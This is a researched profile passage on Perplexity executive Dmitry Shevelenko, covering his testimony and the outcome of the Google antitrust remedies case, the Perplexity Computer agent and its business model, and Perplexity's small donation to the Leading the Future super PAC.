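The government made Shevelenko's LinkedIn post, *Choice is the Remedy* (2025), a trial exhibit. In it, he wrote that Google had pioneered many useful technologies, that Perplexity wanted it to succeed, and that it should not be broken up. He then accused Google of corrupting the promise of an open Android and "operating like a mob boss" toward phone makers and carriers.

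These two positions are more compatible than they first appear, because Perplexity objected to contracts, and a court can change contracts without breaking up a company. Its blog post asked for phone makers and carriers to be free to offer what their customers want "without fearing financial penalties or access restrictions" (quoted in Montoya, 2025, *Analyzing Week One of Google Search's Antitrust Remedies Trial*). Perplexity also had practical reasons for moderation. Shevelenko testified that it relied on outside firms that collected ranked results from search engines, including Google's.

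A lawyer asked Shevelenko whether any company except Google could run Chrome at its current scale without making it worse or charging for it, and he answered, "I think we could do it." Google was arguing that no other company could, so his answer helped the case for a sale that he said he didn't want. Witnesses from OpenAI and Yahoo also said their companies would be interested in buying Chrome.

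Shevelenko explained that some buyers would be worse than others. He worried that OpenAI might buy Chrome and then neglect Chromium, the free software that Chrome and many other browsers are built on, or stop making it freely available. Perplexity was building its Comet browser at the time. If the court was going to force a sale anyway, it made sense for Perplexity to offer to buy Chrome. He also said he did not want a remedy that "cripples" Google's ability to build good products for others to improve on.

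This explanation fits Perplexity's August 2025 offer for Chrome less well. Mehta had not yet ruled, so nobody had ordered Google to sell anything. In *Perplexity's Bid for Google Chrome Is Mostly Mischief* (2025), the columnist Dave Lee set the offer against Google's defense that Chrome would wither under another owner. A public offer was a convenient reply to that defense, and it linked a small company's name with one of the most widely used products in the world. Perplexity had earlier proposed to buy TikTok as well, when the US government was threatening to ban it.

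### Google's answer

Google argued that the market for AI products was already fiercely competitive and that it had removed the restrictions Mehta objected to. Peter Fitzgerald, who runs its partnerships with device makers, testified that Perplexity, OpenAI, Microsoft and others were now in talks with the same phone makers and carriers as Google, and that all their apps could sit on one phone. Perplexity's deal with Motorola supported Google's argument because it showed that a start-up could get onto a major brand's phones, although Shevelenko had described the deal as a sign of how much Google could block.

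A better argument for Google was that AI products can grow without default placement. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, pointed to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which had gained tens of millions of users within about a month. ChatGPT had more than 100 million daily users by the end of 2024, most of whom reached it through OpenAI's own website and apps. Google's contracts therefore can't fully explain Perplexity's size. Still, OpenAI's Nick Turley called distribution "existential" even for his company, which is much larger than Perplexity, and said each additional user helps OpenAI improve the product.

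Google offered to accept a three-year ban on exclusive contracts, covering Gemini as well as search, if it could keep paying for placement. This was close to what Perplexity had asked for. The two companies differed mainly over the payments, which Google regarded as ordinary competition, while Shevelenko thought phone makers needed to be free of "the threat of revenue loss".

### Mehta's decision

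On September 2, 2025, Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Google can no longer require a phone maker to take one of these products in order to be paid for another, and it can't tie payments to keeping a product in place for more than a year. But he let the payments continue, because stopping them would do "crippling" harm to some of the companies that receive them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gets about 85% of its revenue from Google.

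Suppose, to use invented figures, that Google pays a carrier $10 per phone for several placements, including $2 for the assistant button. Under an all-or-nothing contract, a carrier that gives the button to Perplexity could lose the whole $10, so Perplexity has to offer more than $10. If Google must pay for each placement separately, Perplexity only has to offer more than $2. That is much less, but Perplexity still has to pay for every phone, including those whose owners never press the button. Google can also offer more for the button, and its willingness to lose billions on Samsung suggests that it would.

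Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome, saying the government had "overreached". He also refused to ban payments. The government's own economist, Tasneem Chipty, had calculated that a ban on payments could move 31 percentage points of the search market from Google to competitors, while selling Chrome could move about 7. She did not expect the whole shift to happen at once, since some companies would keep Google because it was better.

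The judge also rejected a rule against retaliation because he found it too vague, although Shevelenko had told him that Perplexity feared retaliation. He also declined to make Google show users a screen for choosing a search engine.

Mehta cites Shevelenko's testimony throughout the opinion, mostly for basic facts about how Perplexity writes its answers, which companies train their own AI models, and how Perplexity's valuation rose from $1 billion in spring 2024 to $9 billion that December. The most important citation is in a finding that rival AI products have had "some success" in getting distribution. Mehta gives the Motorola deal as an example, but notes that Perplexity won't be on the home screen or have a wake word. The government's lawyers had cited the same pages in their proposed findings to show how limited Perplexity's success was. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic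 Antitrust Case Against Google* observed that this part of the opinion echoed many of Google's arguments.

Mehta did not think banning exclusive contracts would be enough. He expected most phone makers to keep choosing Google, whose long dominance had given it more data and a better product. So he also ordered Google to share some of its search index and data on users' behavior with qualified competitors, and to sell them search results for a limited period. He rewrote the government's definition of a competitor so that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could qualify.

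Under the ruling, Perplexity could apply to get search results directly from Google if it showed that it planned to compete in or with the search market and met the court's security requirements. That access could matter more to Perplexity than another preloading deal. Besides its own index, Perplexity was using Google's rankings through intermediaries, an arrangement much like the one Reddit challenged in its lawsuit that October.

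### The appeals

The final judgment followed in December 2025. It runs for six years, with a technical committee to help enforce it. Mehta had said most of it would take effect after 60 days, but PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies* reports that the judgment set the delay at 180 days, which would put the start in mid-2026.

Both sides appealed. Google filed its notice on January 16, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*, and the Justice Department and a group of states filed theirs on February 3, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly ruling, arguing that it won its position by having the better product. The government wants tougher remedies, and the states are asking for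 a ban on Google's payments to be the default. Without a ban, they say in a filing covered by Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, Google can use the profits of its past conduct "to buy tomorrow's defaults".

The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The appeals court had not scheduled one when the Justice Department filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on October 21. The parties are still arguing in Mehta's court about what his order requires.

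If the government wins a ban on payments, Perplexity will no longer have to outbid Google for a place on phones, although it will still have to outbid OpenAI and Microsoft. If Google gets the monopoly ruling overturned, the ban on exclusive contracts will probably be lifted too, and Google could then use its contracts to limit the deals phone makers can make with Shevelenko.

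## Agents, outside roles and political spending

In early 2026, while both sides in the Google case were filing appeals, Perplexity was changing what it sold. Its main new product was an AI agent called Perplexity Computer. Goldman (2026) described it as new on February 26 in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*. Shevelenko made his fullest case for it that May on the Big Technology podcast.

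### How Computer works

The idea came out of the CES trade show in January, and Perplexity's staff first used it as a bot in the workplace chat service Slack. Shevelenko confirmed this account to Jason Hiner, who hosts The Deep View. Perplexity could move quickly because it already had a search index and the Comet browser, whose assistant could operate websites. It had lacked a model that could plan far enough ahead, but Shevelenko said such models arrived in November and December 2025.

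A user gives Computer an objective, and the software divides the work into parts and sends each part to whichever company's model does it best. Perplexity calls this multi-model orchestration. Shevelenko gave the example of a short personalized podcast. Anthropic's Opus plans it, xAI's Grok does the research because it is fast, OpenAI's GPT writes the script, and Google's Gemini produces the audio. Anthropic's Sonnet then writes the code that joins the clips. The assignments change from week to week.

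Shevelenko also described using Computer himself late one night to find out which models were most popular inside Perplexity. He can't write database code, but Computer queried the company's data warehouse and returned an answer within minutes. He said this would once have taken ten emails.

Shevelenko thinks orchestration gives Perplexity a lasting advantage. He argued that OpenAI's agent, Codex, will never run Gemini and that Anthropic's Claude will never run GPT. This helps Perplexity only if different models stay best at different things. He admitted that a single model twice as good as the next would be bad for the company. But he said the gap between the best two had never been more than about 10% to 15%, without saying how he measured it.

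The host pointed out that Perplexity's suppliers now sell competing agents and could cut it off. Shevelenko replied that the suppliers give Perplexity early access to new models and press it to use them, because they compete with one another for its business. Open models, which anyone can download and run, give Perplexity another option. He is probably right that a cutoff isn't the immediate danger. Price could be a bigger problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic can run their own models at cost while Perplexity has to buy access to them.

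### Revenue against user numbers

Perplexity began 2026 with under $250 million in annual recurring revenue, which is current subscription and similar repeating income expressed as a yearly rate. By about April, that rate had passed $500 million, or about $42 million a month.

The host said that, according to the analytics firm Apptopia, daily use of consumer AI apps had been flat since late 2025 and Perplexity's share of AI search had fallen from nearly 20% in mid-2025. The host also cited Similarweb figures of 5.2 million visits a day for Perplexity and 182 million for ChatGPT, and asked whether companies were turning to agents because the technology was ready or because growth in consumer AI had stalled.

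Shevelenko said he didn't know those statistics and that the number he checked every morning was revenue, "a much more honest metric". He said user counts matter to companies that sell ads, which Perplexity had stopped doing. He also denied that agents were a change of direction, saying people had always used Perplexity for work. He told The Deep View that when he spoke at big banks, usually about five people had the enterprise version, but everyone had recently asked the ordinary phone app about their job.

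Paying customers are better evidence of a useful product than visitors are, but Shevelenko's answer doesn't rule out the host's explanation. A company that has stopped attracting new users also has good reason to charge its heaviest users more. Revenue also isn't profit, since Perplexity pays part of what it charges for Computer to the companies whose models the product uses, and Shevelenko didn't say how much it keeps.

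Customers buy credits for Computer on top of a subscription, because one task might cost five cents and another $50. Shevelenko compared this to Costco, where shoppers pay for membership and then for what they buy. He told The Deep View that someone running a one-person company had just asked to buy $100,000 of credits for the rest of the year. The Max plan costs $200 a month. He did not say how much of the $500 million came from credits, which customers don't have to buy again.

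The host also cited a CNBC article arguing that flat-rate plans had inflated demand for AI by letting people use far more than they paid for. Shevelenko said Perplexity had never subsidized its paying users, and that credits show what people are willing to pay. Asked whether agents might be a novelty, like the earlier craze for AI-generated cartoon portraits, he said that people used more credits each week the longer they had Computer, though in May there was at most a few months of evidence for this.

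He was proud of how few people Perplexity employed. Its recurring revenue had grown from $100 million to $500 million while its headcount grew by 34%. The host said it had 300 employees, and Shevelenko told The Deep View it had around 400.

### Permissions and checking

The host of Big Technology had given Computer permission to read, write and send Gmail messages, edit calendars and download contacts in order to get a daily summary of email and appointments. When the host joked that it might be writing to clients at that moment, Shevelenko answered that Computer does nothing until a user starts a task. He advises businesses to begin without connecting any accounts, then to grant read-only access, which lets Computer prepare a summary but not send an email. He noted that companies give their human employees even wider access.

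This is sensible advice because read-only access prevents the accident he said people worry about, an agent sending confidential information to a thousand wrong addresses. But it doesn't prevent mistakes in the summary itself. Knowing that a person starts every task will also be less reassuring as the tasks get longer. He told The Deep View that agents could plan perhaps a week ahead and that he wanted them to plan six months ahead. He also acknowledged that they sometimes get stuck in a loop and keep using computing power.

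Shevelenko expects people to catch the errors. When the host of Big Technology doubted that anyone should trust Computer with their taxes, Shevelenko said people were using it to check their accountants' work and were finding serious mistakes. Perplexity was about to release a tool called Final Pass that checks every claim in a document, and he said it had found about four errors in an earnings release from the research firm Gartner.

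Computer's own work also needs checking, and Shevelenko holds the user responsible for that, just as someone who hires a cheap accountant has to live with the result. He recommends spot checks, like those a manager makes when there is too much staff work to read in full. He thinks these checks will matter more as AI improves, because people will trust it with more and a missed error will do more harm. But he also likes to say that everyone has just been given 100 employees. Most people have never managed anyone, and spot checks may not protect them well when they have 100 agents.

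### Chinese models

Perplexity has used open models from Chinese labs, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek. Shevelenko said in the interview transcribed by StationLM that the company never uses a service hosted in China. It trains the finished models further, a step called post-training, to improve accuracy and remove political bias, then runs them in US data centers. Tiananmen Square came up as an example. He added that bias matters less when a model is reasoning about pages that Perplexity's search has found.

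Running the models in the United States settles the question of where users' data goes, but showing that retraining has removed every political slant is harder. Shevelenko mentioned research that Perplexity had published on DeepSeek but gave no results from it.

He was impressed by the Chinese labs and thought open models kept prices down. He would worry if the best open models ran only on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, since American companies would then need those chips. He presented this as his understanding of a concern raised by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

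### Jobs

Shevelenko expects AI to make entry-level jobs harder to get. He told The Deep View that knowledge workers will still need initiative, a feel for where AI goes wrong and good judgment about what other people want, and that people mostly acquire these through professional experience. His solution is entrepreneurship, because AI makes it easier to start a business and he thinks young people can learn from building something and failing.

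He is "very optimistic" about their prospects, but his solution doesn't address how people would support themselves while learning from a failing business, without the pay of an entry-level job. Shevelenko had about a decade of salaried work behind him when he founded Tortoise, and investors put in some $11 million. Perplexity also has a financial interest in the outcome. He said customers think of Computer as part of their payroll budget, and some of that money might otherwise have paid a beginner.

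### Regulation and catastrophic risk

Shevelenko said nothing about regulation or catastrophic risk in either podcast. He came closest when the host of Big Technology asked about Mythos, a model Anthropic was withholding because of what it could do in cyberattacks. Shevelenko called the decision "great marketing", whether or not the danger was real, and said he had no access to the model. He thought it was a real concern that AI might become better at exploiting security flaws than at fixing them, but he doubted that Mythos had an entirely new capability, since hacking had been increasing for years.

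He also told The Deep View that he doesn't believe the technology is heading toward "conscious AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work). An AI system could be dangerous without being conscious, so his remark is weak evidence of how he sees the larger risks.

The Milken Institute's page for the 2025 panel with "regulation" in its title includes the panel's name and Shevelenko's biography but none of his remarks.

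### Board seats and current post

Shevelenko has sat on Lazard's board since September 2025. Lazard's profile credits him with several patents in social networking and transport technology, and with deploying robots for Walmart and the catering company Aramark.

The other company board associated with him is Payfare's, a payments company. Neither Lazard's profile nor Summation's podcast biography mentions this post, so it may not be current. Summation still listed him as Perplexity's chief business officer in late August 2026, and no report of a change has turned up.

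### Leading the Future

Perplexity entered electoral politics in August 2025 by backing Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The launch announcement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), named as supporters the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and Perplexity, the only company among them that makes AI products.

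Leading the Future wants a single set of federal AI rules that would override state laws (preemption). It says it favors "sensible guardrails", according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). Its affiliate Think Big supports Democrats, and another affiliate, American Mission, supports Republicans. It is modeled on Fairshake, a network that spent heavily in 2024 to elect supporters of the cryptocurrency industry and defeat its critics.

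Josh Vlasto, who helps lead the group and also worked for Fairshake, denies that it opposes state laws. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), he pointed to its support for the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. The group backed the act after Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. Leading the Future also spent about $8 million opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a state legislator who had pushed for the stronger version.

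Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* criticized the plan as using huge sums of money to discourage politicians from regulating AI. In April 2026, the watchdog group The Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organizations asked Democrats in Congress to reject the super PAC's endorsement. Their letter, *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs*, pointed to donors close to President Trump and warned that preemption would wipe out state laws protecting children and workers.

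The letter goes too far in claiming that the group exists to make sure stronger guardrails never happen, since the group supported the final RAISE Act. The letter's warning about preemption is better founded, because a federal law that overrode the states would remove existing protections unless Congress replaced them with equally strong ones.

The spending probably achieved less than its donors had hoped. Bores lost his primary in June 2026, but to an opponent who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future still had just over $20 million.

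The group's candidates had won most of their primaries. But Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White (2026) counted AI and cryptocurrency money together in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* and found that most of the money spent on competitive races had backed losing candidates.

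### What Perplexity gave

Perplexity gave very little of this money. As of June 2026, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed one donation from the company to Leading the Future, for $100,000. By the end of March, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million, and the Brockmans $12.5 million each. The only donation listed from a Perplexity employee was $100 from a software engineer to a congressional candidate.

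Leading the Future reported raising $125 million in 2025, but according to NOTUS, that includes money raised by its affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. The main super PAC's filing for the year shows $50.3 million. Perplexity's donation was 0.08% of the larger figure and 0.2% of the smaller one, but the super PAC counted Perplexity among its main donors. Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with the super PAC, doesn't have to name its donors, so these records would not show a gift to it, though nothing suggests that Perplexity made one.

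Later filings show no sign of a second donation from Perplexity. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that all of the $25 million the super PAC raised in the first quarter of 2026 came from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. In early December, Citation Needed's election-spending tracker page, *Leading the Future*, listed one AI company's total as $100,000, which matches Perplexity's single donation.

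No comment by Shevelenko on the donation has been found, nor any evidence that he decided to make it. He told The Deep View that he oversees finance, legal affairs, communications and everything else at Perplexity except product and engineering. People who report to him may therefore have handled the payment, but that wouldn't mean he agrees with Leading the Future's goals.
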